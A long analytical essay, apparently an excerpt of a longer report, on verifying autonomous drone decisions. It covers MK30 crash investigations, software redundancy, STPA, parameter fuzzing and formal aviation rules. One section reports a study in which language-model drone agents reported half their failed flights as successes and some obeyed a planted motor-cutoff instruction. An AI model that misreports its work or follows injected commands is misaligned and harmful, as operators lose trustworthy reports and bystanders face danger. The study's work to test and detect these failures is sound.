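Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at a test range in Oregon on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that one was 217 feet up and the other 183 feet up when each cut power to all six of its propellers. Faulty readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, had caused the software to register a landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aircraft accidents, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

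It is less clear what set off the bad readings. Claims Journal, citing NTSB documents, reports that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Either way, the pattern fits a systematic fault, and having a second drone did not protect against it.

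The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches on its underside that pressed in when it touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told reporters that the software confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors agreed. If so, the two switches would have outvoted a mistaken lidar. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The case for the switches is that they work on a different physical principle from lidar, so whatever causes a false lidar reading is unlikely to press them in as well.

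Software teams have tried to get the same benefit by writing several different programs for one job and taking a majority vote of their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read radar data and produced 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further inputs and counted any output that differed from a reference program's as a failure.

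Individually, the programs were reliable; six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as expected if their failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves.

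Voting still reduced failures. Based on the experiment's data, a majority vote among three versions picked at random would fail about 37 times in a million, one-nineteenth the rate of a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. The programmers were students and the program was small, so these ratios may not hold for a modern flight computer. But the experiment does show that having programmers work separately is not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities of their versions.

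Voting among redundant programs also requires answers that can be compared. Three programs that estimate a drone's tilt should agree to within a fraction of a degree, so an outlier is probably wrong. But if the drone is above a parked van, one well-written decision program might choose to wait, another to divert and a third to return to base. No choice then has a majority, even though all three programs may be working correctly.

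### Why software gets a level of rigour

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how civil aviation deals with systematic faults. For hardware, the more severe the effect of a failure, the lower the probability engineers may allow. For software, greater severity means a more rigorous development process, aimed at finding and correcting design errors. The usual guidelines deliberately avoid giving code a failure probability, and the recommended practice for fault trees leaves out software logic errors.

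When a conventional fault tree adds up to $10^{-9}$, that figure covers only hardware failures and would not include an error like the one in the MK30's altitude software.

This weakens part of McAree's contrast, because an autopilot's code has no failure rate either. The autopilot's advantage is that engineers can usually recognise its failures. A tilt error that keeps growing is a failure on any mission, whereas hovering for another minute may be right or wrong depending on what happens below.

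A failure probability for software does make sense in principle. For a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, Pai defines it as

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}(x)$ is 1 if the program gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. All the randomness is in the inputs. Suppose a landing program overlooks white vans on snow and makes no other mistakes. It fails every time it meets one, and its failure probability is the share of deliveries on which that happens. The figure would be higher in Norway than in Arizona with exactly the same code. A company that opens in a new city therefore needs a new figure, even if it has changed nothing on the drone.

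### Failures with no broken part

Some safety equipment already has failure modes of this kind. Hu and Seiler study a way to save weight by replacing a spare sensor with a calculation. On a 1.9 kg aeroplane, software predicts the roll rate from the commands, compares it with the sensor's reading, and declares a fault if the difference exceeds a threshold. The software can raise a false alarm while every part is healthy, or miss a real fault.

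Engineers can put both errors into an extended fault tree if they can estimate the probabilities. That is difficult even here, because the software makes 180,000 comparisons an hour and successive ones are correlated, so engineers can't just multiply the error rate of a single comparison by the number of comparisons. In flight tests, large differences were also more common than the usual bell curve predicts. Still, each alarm is either correct or incorrect, because the sensor is either faulty or not.

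A failure modes analysis of the decision layer has to start from the ways a decision can go wrong while the hardware works and the code runs as written, because there is no list of parts to work from. Five such failures are easy to picture with the drone above the van.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| False belief | The software registers the driveway as clear and lands the drone on the van |
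| Outdated plan | The drone diverts to a backup site that was clear that morning, but a lorry has since parked there |
| Rule applied in the wrong context | The emergency battery rule lands the drone at once, on a road |
| Indecision | The drone turns back and forth between its base and the backup site until it runs out of charge |
| Late decision | The drone diverts after five minutes of hovering, when it can no longer reach the backup site |

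An outdated plan also involves a false belief, but it has a separate row from a misread image because the remedy is fresher information rather than better perception.

One small test of this list is whether it fits accidents with an official cause. The December 2024 crashes fit "false belief" well, since the software classified a drone as landed when it was more than 180 feet up.

Another MK30 accident, in February 2025, is harder to classify. Amazon was testing the drone's emergency landing function, and its staff had deliberately left a cart in the delivery area. An employee then flew a second drone above the MK30. According to NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), the MK30 detected the second drone, descended and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no earlier mechanical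 failure or malfunction.

If the software had not registered the cart, its model of the surroundings was wrong. If it had, and the drone descended anyway, then the software applied a sensible rule for avoiding traffic in the wrong context. The official cause, a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, fits either explanation. The NTSB's coded findings list the event under "Aircraft control - Pilot", a category that predates aircraft like this one.

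A third case is the Pelican, an uncrewed aeroplane made by Pyka. According to the NTSB finding in RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN*, a software error switched the flight control system into its takeoff-abort mode. The throttle was reduced too early, and the aircraft landed hard. "Rule applied in the wrong context" describes the result, but the cause was an ordinary programming error. The list sorts bad decisions by what was wrong with them, so engineers would still have to find out why each one happened.

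None of these accidents involved indecision, a late decision or an outdated plan. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because there are so few cases and because they may tend to end in an unnecessary landing that nobody investigates.

Amazon's crane collisions cannot be counted as an example of failure caused by an outdated plan, because the factual report in NTSB Reports (2025) gives no probable cause. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. According to the report, the ground crew checked for obstacles at about 6:58 that morning. Workers raised the crane to an estimated 197 feet between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49 on a route planned at about 200 feet. An outdated obstacle check would not by itself explain why neither drone avoided the crane. A later Amazon crash in Michigan cannot be counted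 either, because US authorities are still investigating it, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, use a different list. They examine an AI component's output for accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. In their invented example, an assistant for air traffic controllers keeps changing its recommended landing order. This instability resembles that of the drone that cannot settle on a destination. They also trace each failure through later components, because these may dampen it or make it worse.

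Larwood and colleagues do not present their list as complete, the five modes above are also incomplete, and neither list includes probabilities. Belcastro wrote that certifying advanced flight systems would require, among other things, methods for estimating the probability of incorrect decisions.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Leveson later developed a hazard analysis that does not depend on broken parts, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe:

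- to withhold it;
- to give it;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

For example, withholding the command to land is unsafe once the battery is nearly empty, and giving it is unsafe when a van is underneath. If the command comes too late, the drone may no longer be able to reach clear ground. If the descent stops too soon, the drone could be left hovering with its propellers at head height. The analysts then work out how each case could arise, for instance through wrong feedback or a delay, and write requirements to prevent it.

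STPA works better than the five-part list for the two Amazon test accidents. "Motors off while airborne" is an unsafe command whether the lidar error came from rain, dust or a bad update. An analyst who listed it could require independent evidence of ground contact before the motors stop. The February accident is just as easy to describe. The unsafe command was to descend with an obstacle below, whether or not the software had detected the cart.

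STPA does not estimate how often unsafe events will occur. Its advocates deliberately leave out probabilities because they distrust the numbers people assign to software errors and human mistakes. This is reasonable, but it means a company can finish the analysis without knowing whether an unsafe landing will happen once in a thousand flights or once in a million. Analysts can also overlook contexts, and the method does not measure how many they have missed.

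### From a detector's accuracy to a safety target

Pai tries to set a numerical limit on failures for one kind of learned component, using the example of a neural network that looks for "no entry" signs while an airliner taxis, so that the system can warn pilots who are about to enter a restricted area. The safety assessment rates the loss or malfunction of this warning as minor and allows it once per thousand flight hours. Pai divides that allowance among the possible causes and arrives at a limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ for the probability of missing a sign during taxiing.

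The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. A miss therefore takes seven or more bad images. If $p$ is the chance of missing the sign in any one image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing it altogether is

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The overall miss probability reaches the limit when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which reduces the overall miss probability to about $5\times10^{-5}$. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough. Testers would need about 26,400 independent images to estimate its error rate to within 0.012, with at most a one in a thousand chance that the estimate is further off.

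This counters the claim that nobody can set numerical requirements for learned software, but like the two-channel calculation, it assumes that failures are independent. Misses of the same sign are not independent, because successive images of it look much alike. Suppose one sign in a thousand is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. The average miss rate per image could still be below 0.1, but the system would miss at least one sign in a thousand, five times the limit.

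Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the formula only to set requirements. Testers must then check the real system on realistic image sequences, including whether it meets the overall limit of $2\times10^{-4}$. This should reveal the problem with faded signs if the test data contain enough of them. The method also assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign, and it leaves false alarms and the effects of distorted images for later work. The miss rate could also become outdated if the mix of conditions at the airport changes.

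A delivery company could use the same approach for its landing sites. If one driveway in 50 has a vehicle on it, and the detection system misses one vehicle in a thousand, then the system will wrongly classify the site as clear in about one delivery in 50,000. The company can use that figure in a fault tree. To get a similar figure for the choice between waiting and diverting, it would need a large collection of past situations, each labelled with the right decision. Those situations would be harder to label than Pai's images, because anyone can see whether an image contains a sign.

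## How large the space of designs, settings and situations is

McAree's first premise is that autonomy has far more potential configurations than control systems have architectures. This premise is about kinds of design, but "configuration space" could also mean the settings of one design, the internal states of its software, or the situations it may encounter, and the premise is not equally true of all four.

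| What varies | In an autopilot | In the decision layer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | nested feedback loops, as in PX4 | logic-based, reactive, belief-based, neural or language-model programs |
| Settings | gains, speed limits, sensor positions | battery thresholds, waiting times, prompts |
| Internal states | estimated tilt, speed and position | beliefs, and how far each plan has got |
| Situations | gusts, loads, thin air | vans, children, other drones |

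(Robotics engineers use the same term for the set of positions and orientations a body can take. For a rigid drone that takes only six numbers, and it plays no part in this argument.)

### Kinds of design

The number of possible architectures matters to anyone who wants a common standard, but it hardly matters for any one drone, which has only one architecture. Engineers could reuse the customary 6 dB gain margin because control loops on different aircraft work in much the same way, whereas decision-making programs have less in common.

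*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes several families of decision-making software. Most have one layer that sets goals, one that orders the steps and one that controls the vehicle. NASA's CLARAty merges the first two and replans continuously. The subsumption architecture, an early alternative, builds behaviour from layers of simple reactions. In MOOS-IvP, which runs mostly on uncrewed boats and submarines, each behaviour scores the possible actions and the software picks the best compromise. McAree's slides add neural networks, and language models are a more recent addition. It is hard to think of one measurement that could apply to all of these designs as gain margin does to control loops.

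A developer can still choose a design because it is easy to check. The Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), a cut-down rational agent from the University of Sheffield, was based on that idea.

### The states of one agent

LISA works in repeated cycles. In each one, it updates its beliefs from the sensors and notes which beliefs have changed (these changes are the events). It then starts any plan that an event triggers and carries out the next step of every plan already under way. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe the agent's state at the end of a cycle by its beliefs, its events and its position in each plan. With $b$ beliefs and $n_j$ steps in plan $j$, the number of states is at most

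$$N = 2^b \times 2^b \times \prod_j (n_j + 1),$$

where the extra 1 allows for a plan that is idle.

Suppose the delivery drone has 20 beliefs, such as "the site is occupied", and five plans of four steps each. The formula gives $2^{40}\times5^5$, or about $3.4\times10^{15}$ states. A computer examining a million states per second would need about 109 years to examine them all. Each further belief multiplies the total by four, since it can be true or false and may or may not have just changed.

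Far fewer of these states may be reachable. Suppose that five of the 20 beliefs say where the drone is, and exactly one of them is true at a time. The formula allows $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations of those five beliefs and their events, but only 25 are possible, one for each pair of previous and current locations. That restriction makes the total about 41 times smaller. Plans reduce it further. For example, a plan to land at the backup site cannot be on its last step while the drone is at its base.

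Izzo and colleagues give figures for an uncrewed boat that looks for mines. Its program has ten plans, four beliefs that come from sensors and five that report how an action went. If each plan had four steps, those nine beliefs and ten plan positions would allow five billion combinations, even without counting events. Their software built a model with 157,072 states. A second version, which leaves some choices between plans open, had 270,268. Each model took about 38 seconds to build on a laptop. The comparison is rough, because the model also tracks delays, but it suggests the raw formula can be a very poor estimate of the work involved.

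Some of the saving comes from the design of LISA, which handles all waiting events at once. An earlier type of agent handles one event per cycle, so a model of it has to remember which events are still waiting.

The numbers become large again for fleets, because state spaces grow exponentially with fleet size, according to *Computing on the Fly*, the report of a workshop on drone computing by Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026). Three boats with 157,072 states each would have $3.9\times10^{15}$ joint states, slightly more than the formula gave for the single delivery drone. Again, many of those may be unreachable, and boats that never affect one another don't need a joint analysis.

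### Why size is not the main obstacle

An autopilot has infinitely many states, yet a single Lyapunov function covered every tilt error in the earlier control loop because the autopilot's structure lets one case stand for many others. The agent with $3.4\times10^{15}$ states is harder to verify, even though it has fewer states. The difficulty of verifying a decision-making program therefore depends more on how much of this structure it has than on how many states it has.

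When rules are simple, engineers can often cover many situations by checking a few. For example, one rule sends the drone to its backup site when 30 seconds of reserve remain. If the drone can reach the site with 30 seconds of reserve, it can also reach it with 40 or 100, so an engineer needs to check only the 30-second case. The battery rules in PX4 are similar. Three thresholds divide the battery's charge into four ranges, and every level within a range gets the same response.

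Belief-based agents are structured differently, because each plan usually depends on only a few beliefs. Suppose a plan to divert depends on three of the drone's 20 beliefs. An engineer can check the eight combinations of those three without repeating the check for each of the 131,072 combinations of the other 17. This saves less work when plans interact. LISA can run several plans at once, and Izzo and colleagues give the example of one plan whose action is "go left" while another's is "go right". Each may be harmless alone, so the engineer has to check them together. In a program like MOOS-IvP, every active behaviour can influence the choice of action, so less can be checked separately.

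Many neural networks consist of neurons that are either off or respond linearly to their input. While the same neurons stay on, the whole network is a linear formula, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. But 300 such neurons have up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, about $2\times10^{90}$. Most never occur, and checking programs can rule out large groups of them together. Even so, the inputs are split into many small regions, each with its own formula, and nobody designed these regions to match meaningful categories such as "van" and "no van".

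Situations are the hardest of the four to count, because nobody wrote them down. A belief such as "the site is clear" stands for an unlimited number of scenes. That makes the agent easier to check, but only if the scenes it groups together really do call for the same response. An empty driveway and a driveway with a thin cable across it might both count as clear. A complete search of the agent's states would treat them as one case and so could not reveal the mistake. (Ways to measure how many situations a set of tests has covered are a separate subject.)

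### Faulty settings in ordinary autopilots

The other half of McAree's premise, that control systems have few architectures, seems fair for drones, but those systems can have a very large number of possible settings. In *RVFUZZER*, Kim, Kim and colleagues counted 247 configurable control parameters in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that competes with PX4. If each parameter had only two possible values, there would be about $2\times10^{74}$ combinations, far more than the number of states of the agent above.

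They searched ArduPilot and PX4 for dangerous setting values by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each test was a simulated flight, and it failed if the drone strayed too far from its commanded state for too long. The search relied on a pattern from control theory. If raising a setting makes the drone unstable, raising it further should leave it unstable or make it worse. Repeated halving can therefore find the edge of the safe range among a million values in about 20 flights.

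Kim and colleagues found 89 faults in the two programs, 87 of them new. In 63 cases, the software accepted a value outside the range its developers had documented. In the other 26, the documented range included dangerous values. A fixed range can be wrong because the safe values also depend on the hardware, the wind and the other settings.

The halving method assumes that if one value of a setting is safe, every value between it and the default is safe too, which is not always true. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an ArduPilot setting that specifies where the drone's motion sensor sits. Because a value of −2.5 tested safe, the method skipped everything between there and the default of zero, but some values between −1 and 0 were unsafe.

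Han and colleagues also looked at combinations in which each setting was within its recommended range. Simulating every combination would have taken too long, so they trained a neural network to predict the drone's next state and used its predictions to decide which combinations to try next. They checked 46,500 combinations of 20 ArduPilot settings, flagged 2,319 as bad and confirmed 2,036 of those in a simulator. Most led to a potential loss of thrust or a departure from the planned path, and only two led to crashes. The software would refuse a further 564 before take-off but did not check for them later. Because the search targeted bad combinations, these figures do not show how often an ordinary user would choose one.

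Narrower ranges help but reduce flexibility. The tightest set of ranges that Han and colleagues published contained one bad combination among the 28 they had validated, while the loosest contained 133 out of 236. A manufacturer that sells one drone for one job could avoid bad combinations by testing a single combination and locking it. It could also lock the battery thresholds in the decision layer, but that would not help the drone handle situations involving vans.

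Later searches have used more of the structure of control systems. *ConTest* uses Lyapunov functions to guide its search and is guaranteed to be effective as long as errors in the drone model stay within a bound. It found 253 faults in ArduPilot and PX4, 58 of them new.

Other faults involve no instability. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) checks a drone's behaviour against written safety policies while varying the user's commands, the environment and the settings. In one of its examples, a drone opens its parachute too close to the ground. No stability test would catch that, so someone first has to specify the minimum safe height. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, 2026) reports 87 faults in ArduPilot and 35 in PX4, including errors in the logic for following waypoints. Of the ArduPilot faults, 78 were previously unknown, even though several teams had already searched the same program.

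These results weaken the claim that control software is simple, but do much less to weaken the claim that it is easier to assure than decision-making software. A computer could run tens of thousands of tests unattended because it could detect a failure, such as a growing gap between commanded and actual position. An automated search for bad decisions would need an equally clear criterion for failure.

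### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a light show with 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the layers of drones did not rise evenly at take-off, and drones collided as they moved to their first positions. Many fell, and one weighing about a kilogram hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

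WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports the investigators' final findings, which are mostly about settings:

- The centre of the show was about 5 metres from where it should have been, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths.
- The heading was wrong by about 7 degrees, and the show flew about 18 metres closer to the spectators than planned.
- When the pilot adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.
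- The pilot's laptop still had a 5-metre buffer for the geofence (the boundary that the drones must not cross), although the company had reduced it to 1 metre 12 days earlier.

A small angle can matter this much because the error grows with distance from the show's centre. A 7-degree turn moves a point 150 metres out by about 18 metres.

Checking each value against a permitted range would probably not have prevented the accident, because a show can face in any direction and 5 metres had been the company's own standard less than two weeks before. It would have worked better to check that the programmed centre matched the place where the drones were standing and that all the drones had the same centre. Both checks are easy with any number of drones, but the investigators found that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently checking such settings before launch. The company has since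 added one, along with more setup time and training. The official probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show.

The drones in Orlando had no decisions to make because the company had planned their routes in advance. The pilot made the one difficult decision, which was whether to pause the show after the collisions or let it continue. He let it continue because he judged that recovering drones in mid-air was riskier, and there were no further incidents.

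### Drones that take instructions in English

A decision layer built on a language model enlarges the space in several of the senses above. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested 22 models with DroneServer, a program that lets a language model fly a drone from instructions in plain English. The model runs on the ground and receives the request along with descriptions of 98 tools, such as taking off or flying to a point. It calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it reports that the mission is finished. The autopilot keeps its own control loops, which run hundreds of times a second, while a model typically takes 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn.

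The instructions can be quite open. In one test, they were to take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move one metre that way and land. Models from five providers all managed this on two real quadcopters, with twenty attempts for the ten combinations of model and aircraft.

Nobody could list the inputs to such a system the way Izzo and colleagues listed LISA's beliefs. Any English sentence is a possible instruction, and the model's only memory of the mission is the text of the conversation so far. The tool descriptions are also part of the input, and they add about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every request. There are $98^{10}$, or about $8\times10^{19}$, possible sequences of ten tool calls, not counting the choices of altitude or destination.

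Small models running on a laptop had failed most of their missions, so Ramos Silva and Burke gave three of them fewer tools to test whether the size of this interface was the problem. They concluded that the models had failed mainly because of their own errors rather than the length of the tool descriptions.

A greater difficulty is that a drone that passes a test once may fail it the next time. When Ramos Silva and Burke reran 17 flights that had passed, only 14 passed again. An agent like LISA, with its plan choices fixed, would respond the same way each time to the same beliefs and events.

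The models also handled routine missions unevenly. On ArduPilot in simulation, eight of the 11 main models passed at least 90% of them. In one mission, the drone had to hover for about ten seconds, and the models came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. If the hover time counts towards a pass, only one model reaches 90%.

An operator could not rely on the models' own reports either. Of 124 failed flights, the models reported 62 as successes. Messages from DroneServer led to 28 of these false reports. The messages were usually true but misleading, such as "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. The other 34 false reports came from the models alone.

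Some of the lost structure returns when the model's words become commands. A request to fly somewhere ends up as a set of coordinates, which DroneServer can compare with a geofence regardless of how the request was phrased or which model received it. In 110 simulated trials, the models received an instruction to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the fence. They declined in 48 trials and sent commands in the other 62, and the server rejected every command that would have crossed the boundary.

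Asking the model itself to confirm a command was much less effective. In another test, the input contained a planted instruction to cut the motors. A model that kept following this instruction also confirmed the command when the server requested confirmation.

The geofence result comes from tests that the developers wrote themselves, and the fence checks only whether a command would take the drone across a horizontal boundary. It would not have stopped a model that kept the delivery drone hovering over the parked van until the battery ran low, because the drone would have stayed inside the boundary.

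## What counts as a correct decision

Numerical requirements define what counts as a failure for an autopilot. Engineers commonly limit the overshoot (how far the drone swings past a commanded value), the settling time (how long it takes to stay close to that value) and the tracking error (how far it lags behind a moving command).

The tilt loop from earlier has a gain of 10 per second and a delay of 0.05 seconds. If the commanded tilt jumps by 10 degrees, the drone overshoots by about 0.4 degrees and stays within 0.2 degrees of the command after about 0.3 seconds. If the command moves steadily at 10 degrees per second, the drone follows 1 degree behind. A requirement might allow 1 degree of overshoot and half a second to settle, and engineers who disagree about whether the drone met it can resolve the disagreement by measuring the same recording.

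### Writing down "choose a safe landing site"

For the delivery drone above the parked van, an engineer might start with the rule "land only where nothing stands within five metres". This keeps the drone off the van, but it also forbids landing on a wide driveway with a flowerpot on it and allows landing on an empty road or a pond.

The engineer could then forbid roads and water and replace "nothing" with "no people, animals or vehicles". The flowerpot would no longer rule out a landing, but neither would a greenhouse roof. A longer list could exclude greenhouses, railway lines and overhead cables, but it would also exclude more places where a sensible pilot might land. If the battery is nearly empty and the only open ground within reach is a quiet lane, the rule forbids every available landing, but the drone comes down anyway. An exception for emergencies would have to specify which condition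 to give up first.

A ranking such as "choose the reachable site with the lowest risk of injury" avoids that problem because it always gives an answer. But the answer will often be an empty field, and the customer won't get the parcel. The engineer could instead allow the customer's driveway whenever the risk there is below one in a million. That requirement is reasonable and exact, but the drone would have to estimate the risk within seconds, including the chance that a child runs out of the house during the descent.

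### What a proof about decisions establishes

Verification results have a common form: if the environment satisfies $A$, the behaviour satisfies $B$, or

$$A \Rightarrow B.$$

In the robustness theorem for attitude control, $A$ was that the disturbances stay within given bounds, and $B$ was that the error shrinks. For the delivery drone, $A$ might be "the detector reports every vehicle on the site" and $B$ "the drone never starts to descend onto a vehicle". If the program were simple and handwritten, an engineer could prove from its rules that $A$ implies $B$.

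One danger is that $A$ is false in the real world, for instance because the detector misses a van. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, quantifies this effect. With a perfect sensor, their model of an uncrewed aircraft always turned right when another aircraft approached head-on. With a sensor that recognised 95% of such approaches, it did so on only 87% of the possible runs. The loss exceeds five percentage points, probably because a run can include several encounters. The chance of recognising three in a row, for example, is $0.95^3$, or about 86%.

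The other danger is that $B$ is not what anyone wanted. A drone that hovers over the driveway until its battery dies never starts to descend onto a vehicle, so it satisfies $B$. Engineers can add that the drone must eventually land, but that requirement sets no deadline or location. Engineers can also make almost any theorem easier to prove by assuming more or promising less, so the number of proved properties is little evidence of safety until someone has read them.

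### Rules written for pilots

Aviation already has written rules of behaviour. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues used an automatic checker to confirm that a rational agent flying a simulated uncrewed aircraft satisfied 23 properties. Eight of these came from the UK's Rules of the Air. The other fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, which is what people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules.

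Some rules lose very little in translation. An aircraft must not taxi without permission, which becomes

$$\Box\,(B\,\text{taxiing} \Rightarrow B\,\text{clearance given}).$$

The box means "always", and $B$ here means that the agent believes what follows. Permission is either given or not, so the formula captures nearly all of the meaning of the English.

The rule for a head-on approach is that each aircraft must turn right. Its formula is

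$$\Box\,(B\,\text{intruder} \Rightarrow \Diamond\, B\,\text{emergency avoidance}),$$

where the diamond means "eventually". The right turn has disappeared, because a separate route planner has to supply it. The urgency has gone too, since an agent that switched to emergency avoidance an hour later would still satisfy the formula. And both halves are about what the agent believes, which matches reality only because Webster and colleagues assumed accurate sensors.

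Two other rules became the same formula. One requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and the other forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. This makes sense because, in this design, the agent can only respond to an intruder by switching to emergency avoidance. But the 23 properties therefore cover fewer than 23 different behaviours.

Airmanship was harder to express formally. One requirement is that the commander should try to complete the mission. In the formal version, the agent keeps that goal until it believes the mission is complete, even if completion has become impossible. A delivery drone with this property would keep the delivery as its goal even when its battery was almost empty, although no pilot would read the English sentence that way. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that it may be better to let the agent give up. They also had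 to specify that the agent should stop trying to complete a mission once it is over, which nobody would think to tell a pilot.

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without the regulator's permission. To check the distance, Webster and colleagues needed a model that included positions and speeds. In that model, the aircraft passed an intruder at 1,129 feet, but in a more detailed flight simulator it passed at 820 feet. The results differed partly because the model let the aircraft change heading instantly. With a realistic turn rate, the model's figure fell to 929 feet. All three distances satisfy the rule, but if the limit had been 900 feet, the aircraft would have complied in the model and not in the simulator. The rule also suits crewed aircraft better than delivery drones, which can't reach a customer's house without coming within 500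 feet of it.

In their earlier report, Webster and colleagues call the Rules of the Air "neither precise nor unambiguous". The rules can also conflict. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, but it must turn right to avoid a head-on collision. A sensible pilot sometimes breaks a rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, so turning right would increase the danger. When the researchers enabled their agent to respond to this, it no longer satisfied the original property, and they had to write a new one that accounted for the other aircraft's intention. The improved agent is probably safer, but only if it can judge that intention correctly.

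### Comparison with a human pilot

It might be easier to ask whether the software decides as well as a qualified pilot would. Costello and Xu took this approach in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, which looks at helicopters landing on unprepared ground. For these landings, US Navy and Marine Corps pilots use a checklist called SWEEP, which covers the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, an escape route and the engine power available.

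They turned the checklist into a specification, a sequence of steps and ten conditions that must all hold, and tried it on 11 invented sites. One site met every condition, each of the others failed one, and the specification accepted only the good site. This confirms that the conditions fit together, but not that software can tell whether each one holds. For example, the specification assumes that the software can sort obstructions into threats and non-threats. A pilot knows that the rotor's downwash will blow a tumbleweed away but won't move a tall bush, and much of a pilot's judgement consists of knowledge like this. Four senior naval officers found the method an adequate model of a qualified pilot's behaviour, provided its assumptions were valid.

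Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, analysed flights of a UH-1 helicopter that chose its own landing spots, with a safety pilot on board. In six scripted flights in Virginia, it landed 33 times and met every requirement in its contract. It found clear ground with a slope of less than 3 degrees, and it broke off its approach when someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone. On one flight, the safety pilot rejected two spots that satisfied the contract, because one was too close to a road and the other too close to people. The software accepted the first valid spot it found without looking for a better one.

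During a Marine Corps exercise in the Californian desert, the helicopter made another 46 landings over 15 flights. The usual problem there was too much caution. The software treated any object 11 inches high as an obstacle, including small shrubs, and rejected sites where the pilot could land. At one site, Marines had laid out sandbags to mark the landing spot. The software classified them as an obstruction and chose a different spot.

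The helicopter also did some things well, such as landing in a cloud of dust that the safety pilot considered a full "brownout". Costello and colleagues conclude that none of its decisions in the desert would have created an unsafe condition. Even so, the senior officers who qualify pilots all agreed that it was not capable of making decisions reserved for a qualified pilot.

Like the five-metre rule for the driveway, the contract allowed some poor sites and excluded some good ones. Comparison with a pilot exposed both problems, and it has an advantage over a written list because nobody had to think of sandbags in advance.

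But the comparison is a rather loose standard. The same test pilot flew every flight, so the results partly depend on one person's preferences. The pilot once took over to land closer to high-ranking officers who were waiting to see the helicopter, a reason that had little to do with safety. The software was also a demonstration system with deliberately large clearances, so some of its caution came from the contract.

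Even if the software passed a test, the result would be hard to interpret. A commanding officer who has seen a pilot make good decisions can expect reasonable ones in new situations, because people share much general knowledge. Software that agrees with a pilot on 46 landings might fail on the next one for a reason that would never affect a person.

### Measuring collision avoidance by its results

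The collision avoidance systems already used on airliners are the strongest counterexample to the claim that decisions cannot have numerical requirements. They decide whether a pilot should climb, descend or do nothing, often with imperfect information and only seconds to spare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the current system, TCAS, and its successor, ACAS X. TCAS uses handwritten rules, while ACAS X looks up each possible manoeuvre's score in a very large table.

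Engineers judge both by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The main measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{near collision with the system})}{\Pr(\text{near collision without it})}.$$

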